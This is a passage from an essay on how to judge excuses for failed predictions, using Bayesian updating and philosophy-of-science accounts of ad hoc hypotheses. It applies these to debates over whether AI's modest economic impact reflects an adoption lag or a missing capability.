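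Replacing the auxiliary does not restore the lost confidence either. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, describes a trade-off that applies to almost every rescue. Suppose you take a medicine you believe is safe and then feel ill. You can blame an allergy to your dinner, and if the medicine is safe, the symptoms are indeed more likely with an allergy than with nothing else going on. But you now have to believe both that the medicine is safe and that you have an allergy, and the probability of both is lower than the probability of either alone (unless one is certain given the other). For the believer in the table, the core claim has a probability of 0.84. If slow adoption is the most likely of several explanations and accounts for half of that, the core claim and this explanation together have a probability of only 0.42. A sensible believer can therefore be confident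 that there is some explanation and still doubt the one they offer.

### When the rival view predicted the surprise better

Strevens's formula is simple because it assumes that a failed prediction shows only that *h* and *a* are not both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this assumption is much stronger than it looks. Real evidence is more specific. When a predicted jump in productivity fails to appear, productivity still grows by some particular amount, and the remaining possibilities may differ in how likely they make that amount. The formula is exact only if they all make it equally likely.

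In his defence, Strevens meant to isolate one effect of the evidence, the effect it has by refuting the combination of core claim and auxiliary. Gershman, who adopts the formula, reports Strevens's own warning that it does not hold when the evidence also bears on the core claim in other ways, and adds that such cases are probably rare. In disputes about AI they are probably common, because the other side has often made a prediction of its own. Fitelson and Waterman's objection is therefore a serious one here, but it is easy to repair the rule by adding a second factor:

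new odds on *h* = old odds on *h* × (1 − P(*a*|*h*)) × (probability of the result if *h* is true and *a* is false) / (probability of the result if *h* is false)

Multiplying the two factors gives the likelihood ratio, the measure introduced earlier for comparing predictions. The first factor is how much the failed auxiliary counts against the core claim. The second compares how likely the rescued view and its rivals made the result that occurred. When they made it equally likely, the second factor is 1 and the original rule applies.

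Suppose the rivals made the flat productivity figures twice as likely as the rescued view did. The multiplier drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the believer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.73, and the doubter's falls from 0.30 to 0.11. The odds against the core claim end up about twice as high as they would if no view had predicted the result. If instead the rescued view made the result twice as likely as the rivals did, the multiplier is 1.2 and the believer's probability rises slightly, to 0.92. A failed prediction can therefore support the core claim, but only because the claim with a new auxiliary fits the result better than any rival does.

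An older Bayesian solution, which Jon Dorling published in 1979, shows how much the second factor can matter. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) maintained that probability theory rationally constrains how scientists should revise each hypothesis in a group when they can test only the group. In his original example, Newtonian theory gave the wrong value for a slow acceleration of the Moon, and the calculation had assumed that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Dorling gave the relevant part of Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the tidal assumption 0.6. He also supposed that the observed value was 50 times more likely if the tidal assumption was false than if it was true and Newton's theory was wrong. On these numbers, the probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the tidal assumption falls from 0.6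 to 0.003.

With the same 0.9 and 0.6, Strevens's formula lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78. The two answers differ because Dorling assumed that no plausible rival to Newton predicted the Moon's behaviour either. Without friction from the tides, Newton's opponents found the observation nearly as hard to explain as his followers did, so they gained almost nothing from it. In the repaired rule, the first factor of 0.4 and the second of about 2.4 nearly cancel.

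Someone who holds the rapid-transformation view and wants Dorling's mild verdict on a slow year therefore has to show that people with other views didn't expect a slow year either. This is hard because people who hold the normal-technology view do expect slow years. A capability sceptic has the same problem when AI systems improve faster than the sceptic thought possible, because people who expected rapid progress had predicted that.

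"*h* is false" covers every alternative to the core claim, including ones that nobody has thought of. The normal-technology view is only one alternative to rapid transformation. Others include a long halt in the progress of AI models, and some future that neither camp has described. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, discuss when it is safe to leave the unknown alternatives out of the calculation. It is safe, for example, when at least one of the known theories gave the observation a reasonably high probability. If a result astonishes both AI camps, then, the less astonished camp gains little support, because both may be wrong.

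### Why a view that fits everything gains little

The second factor also answers the common complaint that the other side's theory is too flexible to be refuted. A theory that allows for many outcomes is hard to refute, but it has to spread its probability across them, so it loses credibility relative to any rival that gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

*Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* illustrates this with a die that has 6, 12 or 60 sides. Somebody rolls it without showing you which it is, and reports a 5. All three dice can produce a 5, but a die with more sides spreads its probability over more numbers, so the chances are 1/6, 1/12 and 1/60. If you thought the three equally likely beforehand, you should now give the six-sided die 62.5%, the twelve-sided die 31% and the sixty-sided die 6%. The sixty-sided die lost most of its probability even though it could have produced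 the result.

Bayesian reasoning thus penalises flexibility without a separate rule in favour of simple theories. *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, by Jefferys and Berger, traces the connection to the statistician Harold Jeffreys's work in the 1920s and 1930s. The same reasoning applies to a theory with an adjustable quantity. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* explains that choosing the best value can only improve the theory's fit, but the theory loses probability if the range of values considered possible beforehand is much wider than the range the data allow. Suppose a theory permits any delay from zero to forty years between an invention and its economic effects, all equally likely, and the data fit only delays of eight to twelve years. The data rule out nine tenths of the theory's range, so it should get about a tenth of the credit it would have received for predicting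 that four-year range in advance.

Productivity forecasts work the same way. Suppose one forecaster puts 80% on growth of between 1% and 2% next year, and another spreads their probability evenly from 0% to 10%. If growth is 1.6%, both can call the result consistent with their view, but the likelihood ratio favours the first by 8 to 1. If growth is 6%, the result counts heavily against the first forecaster, who left only 20% for everything outside the 1% to 2% range. A precise forecast can gain more support when it is right because it puts less probability on other outcomes.

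This penalty for vagueness applies only in comparison with a rival that did better. If the hidden die shows a 37, it must be the sixty-sided one, however vague that hypothesis was. The AI Futures Project has a wide two-to-ten-year window for when it expects self-improvement to begin, so if progress exploded in 2031, the group would deserve less credit than someone who had named that year. Likewise, a supporter of the normal-technology view who treats both a boom and a crash in AI shares as normal gains little from either. But an explosion of progress in 2031 would still be strong evidence against a view on which nothing of the kind happens for decades.

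### Mayo's objection: test the auxiliary instead

The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the whole approach. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, calls Dorling's solution a "homework problem" in which one takes a case where scientists blamed an auxiliary and finds starting probabilities that make their choice rational. If the probabilities for Newton's theory and the assumption about the tides are swapped, the same theorem makes it rational to blame Newton's theory instead. Dorling's method also requires the odds that a scientist would have given on the Moon's exact behaviour before anyone had discovered it, supposing Newton to be wrong, and Mayo admits that she has no idea how to set them.

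In her account, scientists look for evidence about the auxiliary. They ask whether it has passed a severe test, meaning one it would very probably have failed if it were false. They do not consider how strongly anyone believes the core claim.

Her main example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice as much bending as Newton's, and the result favoured Einstein's. For about three years, defenders of Newton proposed other causes for the extra bending. One of them, Anderson, suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air enough for it to act as a lens. Critics answered that this would have required a large drop in temperature that nobody had observed, and that the effect under the actual conditions would have been far too small. Another defender, the physicist Oliver Lodge, was passionately attached to a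 Newtonian ether because he believed it let him communicate with his dead son. He probably believed in Newton's theory strongly enough for it to escape blame under Dorling's method. But his colleagues did not count his conviction as evidence, and neither did he, since he went on looking for a physical cause.

One set of photographs from the same expeditions, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with Newton's value instead of Einstein's. The astronomer Arthur Eddington, who favoured Einstein, dismissed them, arguing that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. His explanation was supported by the team at Sobral, who had noted a serious change of focus as soon as they developed some of the plates. Even a small change was enough to ruin the measurement. Newton's defenders had a strong motive to contest this explanation but could not find grounds to.

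Mayo is right that a separate test is far more useful than careful tracking of probabilities, and extending the Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. The believer's 0.84 is an average over two possibilities. If the auxiliary was false, which now has a probability of 0.94, the failed prediction is no reason to doubt the core claim, and the believer should return to 0.90. If the auxiliary was true, the core claim is false and its probability is zero. (The average is 0.94 × 0.90, or about 0.84.) Further argument about whether 0.84 should have been 0.80 can't establish whether the auxiliary was true, but a good survey of how firms use AI might.

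The remaining disagreement is about what to do before anyone has run such a test. Mayo accepts that scientists do not always have a warranted way to assign blame. An astronomer can leave the matter open, but people who have to hire staff, write laws or plan their careers around AI must act on some estimate, and for them a rough probability is better than none. Even Bayesians make modest claims for Dorling's method. Hartmann doubts that it explains much about the history of science and values the Bayesian approach mainly as a guide to method.

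Separate tests demand more of the core claim's critics than of its defenders, however. The auxiliary in the productivity example combined three premises. Critics have to establish all three to refute the core claim, while defenders can clear it by showing that one is false, provided that the fault was large enough to account for the missing growth.

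## Ask whether the rescuing assumption can be tested on its own

A separate test can show whether the auxiliary hypothesis was at fault, but only if the hypothesis implies something to look for, as many do. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (Rowbottom, 2010) argues that auxiliary hypotheses have their own records of tests passed and failed, which scientists can consult when deciding what to give up. Other explanations remove the awkward result and imply nothing else. Critics call such an explanation ad hoc, Latin for "for this", meaning that it was adopted only to save a core claim from one piece of evidence.

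### What philosophers have meant by "ad hoc"

Immanuel Velikovsky believed that a huge piece of Jupiter broke away and repeatedly passed close to the Earth as a comet before it became the planet Venus. He thought these encounters explained the parting of the Red Sea and the fall of the walls of Jericho. Other cultures should have recorded catastrophes on that scale, but several that kept good records at the time mention none. Velikovsky answered that these peoples had collectively forgotten the events because they were so traumatic. *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall, 2003) treats this as close to a pure case of an ad hoc rescue. Velikovsky proposed amnesia for exactly those cultures whose records contradicted his theory, and the proposal implied nothing further that a historian could check.

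Popper would accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if the theory rules out more with it than without it. Velikovsky's amnesia fails this test because, once it is added, no archive can count against the comet, even one that doesn't mention it. Popper also wouldn't accept a large number of agreeing observations as a substitute. Popper (1962) gave astrology as an example of a method that has an enormous mass of observations behind it but still falls short of scientific standards. He made an exception for small repairs, such as the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

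Popper's rule requires new predictions but doesn't require them to come true, so the planet Vulcan satisfies it as well as Neptune does. Worrall therefore asks how much extra evidence the repaired theory gains once people have checked its predictions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos also required some predictions to come true, and he applied this standard to a whole series of repairs. He called a core claim and the changing auxiliary hypotheses around it a research programme. A programme is progressive if the changes keep yielding new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if its members keep adding hypotheses merely to explain events after they happen. Vulcan alone did not make Newtonian astronomy a degenerating programme, but Wilcox reports that scientists went on to propose a range of other causes for Mercury's odd orbit, each with its own problems. Lakatos meant his standard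 for a series like this.

In 1975 Jarrett Leplin listed five conditions, all of which a hypothesis must meet to be ad hoc. One is that it has no evidence except the anomaly that prompted it, no use outside that case and no support from other theory. Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within*, objects that Leplin assumed all scientists share a single concept of "ad hoc". Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, makes the more practical objection that a lack of other evidence is a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is ad hoc. At first the only evidence for Neptune was the orbit of Uranus, yet nobody seems to have called Neptune ad hoc. Conversely, a parapsychologist who holds that sceptical onlookers disturb psychic powers can cite every failed demonstration in front of a sceptic as a case that fits.

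Smid thinks that an ad hoc solution fails to explain something it could reasonably be expected to explain. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone who believes that all bread nourishes could add "except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951". The exception is true, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the bread. It is better to say that the bread contained ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on grain. This removes the same contradiction and also explains the deaths. A forecaster who explains a wrong prediction by saying it was "an unusual year" has only stated an exception.

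Scott (2011) argues in *Moving Too Fast* that the mistake is accepting an assumption too early. Scott calls an assumption ad hoc if the theory's core, its other auxiliary assumptions and the new evidence together neither imply it nor make it highly probable. In the seventeenth century Franciscus Linus, who held that nature contains no vacuum, had to explain the apparently empty space above the mercury in a glass tube. He proposed that an invisible material, the funiculus, filled the space and held the mercury up. But the glass might have had tiny holes, some gas might have passed through it, or the mercury might have given off a vapour, and Linus had no good reason to prefer his explanation. He could have kept his theory, admitted the conflict and waited. A forecaster can likewise say honestly, "I don't know yet why the forecast failed," which is better than presenting a guess as an explanation.

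Scott also argues that motives are irrelevant to whether a repair is ad hoc. If two scientists propose the same repair on the same evidence, it can't be ad hoc for one and sound for the other just because the first wants a grant. A company's financial interest in an explanation is a good reason to check it, but not a reason to think it false.

### The contraction that Popper called ad hoc

Popper's own example of an unacceptable auxiliary came from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, so the Earth had to be moving through the ether too. In the 1880s Albert Michelson, later with Edward Morley, tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along arms at right angles to each other, and reflected them back from mirrors at the ends. If the arms have length *L*, light has speed *c* and the Earth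 moves through the ether at speed *v*, the ether theory gives these times for the round trips:

- along the direction of motion: (2*L*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²)
- across the direction of motion: (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

The first time is slightly longer, but Michelson and Morley found no difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that objects shrink along their direction of motion through the ether. If the arm along the motion shrinks to √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) of its length, the two times become equal. At the speed of the Earth's orbit, about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-metre arm would have to shrink by about 50 nanometres.

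Popper objected that the contraction hypothesis restored the agreement between theory and experiment but had no other refutable consequence. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum replied that it did have one (Giovanelli 2017, *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*). The shrinkage makes the two travel times equal only if the arms were equally long to begin with. If their original lengths were *L*₁ and *L*₂, the times differ by 2(*L*₁ − *L*₂) / (*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)). This difference depends on *v*, so it should vary as the Earth turns and moves round the Sun. The Kennedy–Thorndike experiment of 1932 used unequal arms and found no such variation. The contraction hypothesis was therefore false without a further hypothesis, that moving clocks run slow.

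Popper conceded the point in a later note, but added that the contraction was still less testable than Einstein's theory and so could illustrate how hypotheses can be ad hoc to different degrees. *Independent Testability*, a later paper on the two experiments, argued that Grünbaum's reply fails whether or not we take practical difficulties into account. If we do, the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment could not test the ether theory without contraction. If we ignore them, the experiment becomes a version of the Michelson–Morley experiment. If this argument is right, Grünbaum had not found an independent test, and Popper's first judgement was closer to correct.

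Physicists at the time, including Lorentz, disliked the contraction, but Smid finds no sign that further experimental evidence would have reassured them. To explain why objects contract, Lorentz had to assume that motion affects the forces between molecules as it affects electromagnetic forces, and he had little more than an analogy to support this. In 1925, however, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach denied that the hypothesis was ad hoc. He argued that in Einstein's theory, too, a moving rod is shorter than classical physics predicts.

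The other standard example, the epicycle, has similar problems. Ancient astronomers are usually said to have added epicycles, small circles that ride on a planet's main orbit, just to explain why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. But Worrall points out that the epicycle also implies that a planet should look brightest in the middle of its backward motion, and it does.

Philosophers can argue for decades over their best examples of ad hoc explanations, so calling an AI forecaster's explanation ad hoc is not enough to refute it. The commentator should be able to say whether the explanation predicts nothing new, offers no diagnosis, or is just one of several equally good guesses.

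### Five questions to put to an explanation

A reader can look for these faults without first settling the definition, by asking five questions:

1. Does the explanation predict something besides the surprise?
2. Did its user state it before the surprise?
3. Does it say how large the effect should be and when it ends?
4. Would its user accept it from the other side?
5. Has its user lowered the probability of the core claim by what the rescue costs?

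Imagine a consultant who believes that AI can already do most routine accounting. In January the consultant predicts that by the end of the year an AI agent will halve the time an accounting firm spends on its clients' monthly accounts. The firm has forty offices of equal size. In December the average time saving is 14%, and the consultant says it fell short because most of the staff had no training in using the agent.

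This explanation also predicts something else. Ten of the offices trained their staff in the spring. If a lack of training was the whole problem, those ten should be saving about 50%, which would leave the other thirty at about 2%. If the trained offices save 14% like everyone else, the explanation is wrong. (The keenest offices may have signed up for training first, so the firm would learn more by choosing the next ten at random.) The prediction has to come from the explanation itself because, as Scott warns, people can make any assumption look testable by attaching an unrelated claim to it. If the consultant had blamed the staff's "mindset" and could identify the wrong mindset only by the poor results, there would be nothing to check. The core claim might still be true, but the explanation should get no credit for saving it. An explanation whose prediction nobody has checked yet deserves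 more patience, since the prediction of Neptune went unconfirmed for a year.

An explanation that first appears after the surprise calls for caution but shouldn't be rejected for that reason alone. If the January report said that the savings depended on training, the forecast was conditional and the firm didn't meet the condition. If the consultant first mentioned training in December, training may still be the right explanation. Max Planck introduced his constant to repair theories of radiation that failed at some wavelengths, and Einstein's work later vindicated it. But Worrall argues that data used to construct a repair cannot also support the theory it repairs. The consultant got the idea from the 14%, so only new evidence, such as the figures from the ten trained offices, can count in favour of the core claim. An early warning doesn't help much either if it was one of many. A report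 that listed twenty conditions in January was almost sure to contain one that would fail.

The size of the effect matters because a real effect can be too small to explain the result. Suppose the trained offices save 20% and the others 12%. The consultant was right that training helps, but training everyone would only raise the average from 14% to 20%. Training therefore doesn't explain the miss, because it accounts for only 6 of the 36 missing percentage points and something else must explain the other 30. FitzGerald and Lorentz did much better on this point, since they gave the exact amount by which the arm had to shrink.

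The consultant should also give a date by which the explanation will no longer apply. If all the staff will have finished training by June, the consultant can predict now that the September accounts will show the full saving. Without a date, the consultant could give the same explanation every December. A missing date is a reason for caution the first time, and enough reason to reject the explanation if the consultant repeats it a year later with no new evidence that training is the obstacle.

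We can check whether the consultant would accept the explanation from an opponent by imagining a second firm, where the agent does halve the time. This surprises an accountant who had predicted no saving. The accountant replies that the staff had taken an excellent bookkeeping course, and that the course saved the time, not the AI. Both explanations rely on training to change the result by tens of percentage points, though the consultant will be tempted to call the accountant's an excuse. Popper recommended that anyone who has criticised a rival theory should try the same criticism on their own. A double standard is a reason for caution about the person, but it doesn't make the assumption false. The comparison also suggests giving the course to an office that has no AI agent, to test whether the course saves time by itself.

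The last question is whether the consultant has lowered their confidence enough. Suppose that in January the consultant gave the core claim a probability of 0.8 and thought that, if it was true, there was an even chance that the staff would be able to use the agent well enough. By the odds rule from the previous section, the odds on the core claim should halve from 4 to 2, which is a probability of 0.67. If the consultant blames the training and still says 0.8, readers don't have to reject the explanation for that reason, but they should lower the probability to 0.67. Good evidence that the trained offices save half their time would justify raising it again.

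### How reasonable excuses can add up to an unfalsifiable view

A view can also escape refutation even when none of its explanations is bad on its own. For example, one commentator might expect AI to change the world quickly, while another expects gradual change. Each year they look at whether AI's measured capabilities rose a lot or a little, and whether its effect on the economy was large or small. Both commentators have an explanation for each of the four possible results.

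| Capability | Impact | The commentator who expects rapid change | The commentator who expects gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "It has begun." | "A bubble is inflating the figures." |
| High | Low | "Adoption takes time." | "This is what we expected." |
| Low | High | "The tests miss what the models can do." | "Firms have finally learned to use the older models." |
| Low | Low | "The best models are still inside the laboratories." | "Technologies mature slowly." |

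Every reply in the table could be true, and a researcher could investigate any of them. "Rapid change is coming, but adoption is slow for now" is falsifiable, because a large economic effect this year would contradict it. But no outcome could contradict "Rapid change is coming, and one of my four replies will fit whatever happens." The chemist Joseph Black described this danger in lectures published in 1803, writing that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena."

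Suppose that, whatever the result, the first commentator would claim afterwards that it had been 90% likely. The four results exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, but four claims of 90% add up to 360%. At most one of them can be right. Asking both commentators for all four probabilities before the year begins prevents this. In the order of the table, the first might give 45%, 40%, 5% and 10%, and the second 5%, 60%, 10% and 25%. High capability with high impact would then favour rapid change by 9 to 1, while high capability with low impact would favour gradual change by 3 to 2. Both commentators could still use their replies to explain the result, but it would count against the view that had given it the lower probability.

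Changing what a word means can rescue a prediction, just as adding an excuse can. If the first commentator decides after a quiet year that "transforming the world" meant transforming AI laboratories, the old prediction seems to have survived. Popper allowed people to change their definitions, but he insisted that they treat the result as a new theory and test it from the start.

Scott discusses a proposal, related to remarks by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that would define "ad hoc" by this kind of escape. An assumption would be ad hoc if, when its own new predictions failed, another assumption of the same kind could restore the agreement, as when an astronomer adds one epicycle after another. Scott rejects the definition because it would make the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc. Le Verrier used the idea of an unseen planet again for Vulcan, and he could have kept proposing more planets.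 The objection is sound, but the proposal is still useful. Before accepting "adoption takes time", a reader can ask what its user will say if adoption speeds up and the economy still doesn't change. If the answer is another delay of the same kind, it is time to apply Lakatos's standard and compare the number of excuses over the years with the number of new predictions that came true.

It also helps to keep a list of excuses, because they can conflict. If the first commentator says this year that the tests miss what the models can do, high scores on the same tests next year are weak evidence for rapid change. If the second says during a boom that a bubble is inflating the figures, a later fall in those figures is weak evidence for gradual change unless they are corrected for the bubble.

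## Slow economic impact: is it a lag or a missing ability?

AI models keep getting better at hard tests, but their measured effect on the economy remains modest. Holders of both views can explain this by saying that adoption takes time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) rejects this explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He calls it "cope", a way to avoid admitting what he sees as the real reason, which is that the models can't yet do most of what workers do.

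If the effects are only late, they should arrive as firms adapt, even if nobody trains a better model. If an ability is missing, firms will gain little from adapting until the models improve.

### What the figures show

The broadest American figures on AI adoption come from the U.S. Census Bureau, which samples about 1.2 million businesses in six groups and surveys each group every twelve weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of businesses said they had used AI in some part of their work in the previous two weeks. The share rose to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Census results that a consultant compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

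The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an American research group. A chart that joined the two series would show a jump of about seven points in two months, mostly because of the new wording. The second change, described by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, came in October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term seems to have made little difference.

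Organisations' use of AI has grown more than its effect on their profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. In it, 37% said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI widely. Eighty per cent said it had made them personally more productive. The 37% figure could stay flat while the effect grew at organisations that already had one. But the share who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant was also flat, at about 6%.

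*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the study of 100,000 developers mentioned earlier, found a similar gap in software. The developers all used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately. The gain shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote about 17 times as much code, but they made only 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as much software. The researchers also found that new apps had multiplied in most of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen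 in any of the four.

### Why the benefits could arrive late

A firm that buys an AI system also has to connect it to the firm's records, train staff, decide who is responsible for mistakes and often change the order in which people do the work. Regulation can add years. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, rather than the parts that are still slow.

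Demirer and colleagues put a number on this kind of bottleneck. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This quantity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights (an assumption for simplicity), the output of a single stage is

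output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the code that AI helps to write and *H* is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. Doubling the human effort as well would double the output.

The formula doesn't explain why people still review the code. Firms may not yet have arranged for AI to do it, which would be a lag, or AI may not do it reliably enough, which would be a missing ability. Demirer and colleagues allow for both, writing that the constraint will loosen if models produce code that needs less review or if AI tools spread to the later stages.

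*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes a bottleneck that explains why gains are small. In its theory, general-purpose technologies such as the computer pay off only after firms have invested in new processes, skills and business models. National accounts miss much of this investment because it leaves no machine or building behind, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

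A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. One year it takes ten of them off production to redesign the work and retrain the others, and output drops to 90. The firm still pays 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten have developed a valuable new way of working. The next year all 100 employees make 115 units, and measured productivity jumps by 28%. This overstates the gain, because part of the output comes from the new way of working, which nobody counted among the firm's inputs. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

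For a whole economy, the error affects the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The error is roughly

(share of output due to uncounted assets × growth of those assets) − (uncounted investment as a share of output × growth of that investment)

Suppose early on firms put 2% of output into uncounted investment and raise the amount by 50% a year, while the resulting assets account for 1% of output and grow by 20% a year. Official growth is then 0.8 percentage points too low. Years later, uncounted investment might be 4% of output and grow by 5% a year, while the assets account for 6% of output and grow by 10% a year. Official growth is then 0.4 percentage points too high.

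Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level, once they count assets related to computer hardware and software that the official figures leave out. In a 2018 version of the paper, they also looked for the same effect from AI and found it small but growing. The J-curve theory is therefore older than ChatGPT and wasn't invented to explain away chatbots' lack of economic effect.

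The weakness of the J-curve explanation is that a fall, a flat stretch and a rise in productivity each fit some part of the curve. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in a note that Fortune (2026) quoted in February that AI might have a J-curve effect, then added, "Maybe not." Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the upward part of the curve had become visible. He put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The Decoder pointed out that he had co-founded an AI consulting firm.

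Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, answers with a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. By that measure, total factor productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But a supporter of the J-curve could reply that firms are still investing heavily in things the statistics miss. Productivity figures can support the theory only if someone says beforehand which stage the economy has reached. Brynjolfsson has done this, so a return to growth of 1.4% over the next few years would count against him.

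### What Solow's computer paradox can and cannot support

The usual precedent for a lag is the computer. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But from 1995 to 2004 American productivity grew by nearly 3.0% a year, according to an analysis for EIG (2026) by Chad Syverson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper. Anyone who had concluded in 1987 that computers were economically useless would have been wrong.

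Like the electric dynamo, the computer shows that a technology can take a long time to raise productivity, but it doesn't show that AI is in such a delay. We remember Solow's remark that computers were missing from the productivity statistics because computers did eventually raise productivity. Technologies that never do are also missing from the statistics, but they aren't remembered as paradoxes. To use the computer as evidence about AI, we would need to know how often technologies that looked like this at the same stage went on to raise productivity.

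Solow's paradox is also an ambiguous example of a lag. Between 1987 and 1995 firms reorganised their work, but computers also became much cheaper and more powerful, and many more were connected to networks. Some of the later productivity gain came from abilities that 1987 machines lacked. Someone who agrees with Patel can therefore cite the same history to argue that the benefits arrived when the technology was good enough.

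The boom also ended, and Syverson's lecture slides *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022) show that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In his analysis for EIG, a sustained rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade than otherwise. He calls that substantial but hardly unprecedented. A repeat of the computer boom would fit the normal-technology view well but fall far short of what the rapid-transformation view predicts.

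### Patel's objection and Byrnes's immigrants

Companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and bad hires are expensive. Patel argues that an AI able to do everything a human employee does would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and a firm that had tested one copy would know what it was getting with the next. Companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such a system. AI companies' revenue is nowhere near that, so Patel concludes that current models can't do the work.

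He quotes Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately. Byrnes argues that AGI will be able to do it too, whatever the answer is.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of immune cell or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that this would take a separate training project for one small task, while a human assistant learns to read a laboratory's slides from a few corrections. Most jobs, he argues, involve hundreds of such tasks that change from day to day. AI companies pay experts to teach models to use browsers and spreadsheets, which Patel takes as a sign that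 the companies don't expect models to pick up such skills by themselves soon.

There are good replies to the immigrant argument, though none of them disposes of it:

- It is about AI that can do whatever a skilled immigrant can, and few people claim that current models can. A tool that does half of a job reliably may need more reorganisation than a new employee, because somebody has to separate that half from the rest. An incomplete ability can therefore cause a lag.
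- Skilled immigrants do not all fit in immediately. A foreign doctor or lawyer usually has to requalify before practising. An AI system can't hold a licence or lose one, so in these professions the rules would delay even a very capable system.
- An immigrant usually fills a post that already exists. If a firm hired a thousand excellent programmers and left one person to approve releases, it would soon meet the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues measured.

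Patel could answer the last point by saying that a truly human-level system could also approve the releases. That seems right wherever the law and customers allow it. The argument succeeds against anyone who says that today's models already match human staff and that only slow adoption hides this. It is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that firms get little from today's tools until they change how they work.

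It still matters to them, because if the models lack an ability that most jobs require, slow economic change is weak evidence of how strong the barriers outside the AI system are.

Patel still expects AGI within the next decade or two and thinks people underestimate how much it will change. He says people who expect a rapid transformation reply that the missing ability doesn't matter much, because AI will first automate AI research, and the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. This is a judgement about probabilities, and AI's slow economic impact is weak evidence either way.

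Patel's own explanation can become as flexible as the one he attacks. He admits that Gemini 3, a model from late 2025, would have persuaded him in 2020 that AI could automate half of all knowledge work. Since AI hasn't done so, he concludes that work requires more than he had realised, and he expects to reach the same conclusion in 2030 about some other missing ability. Someone who infers a missing ability from low revenue can do so every year that revenue stays low. To his credit, Patel named the ability in advance and gave dates. He expects AI companies to make significant progress on learning from experience by 2030 and thinks reaching human level at it may take five to ten years.

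### Is adoption fast or slow?

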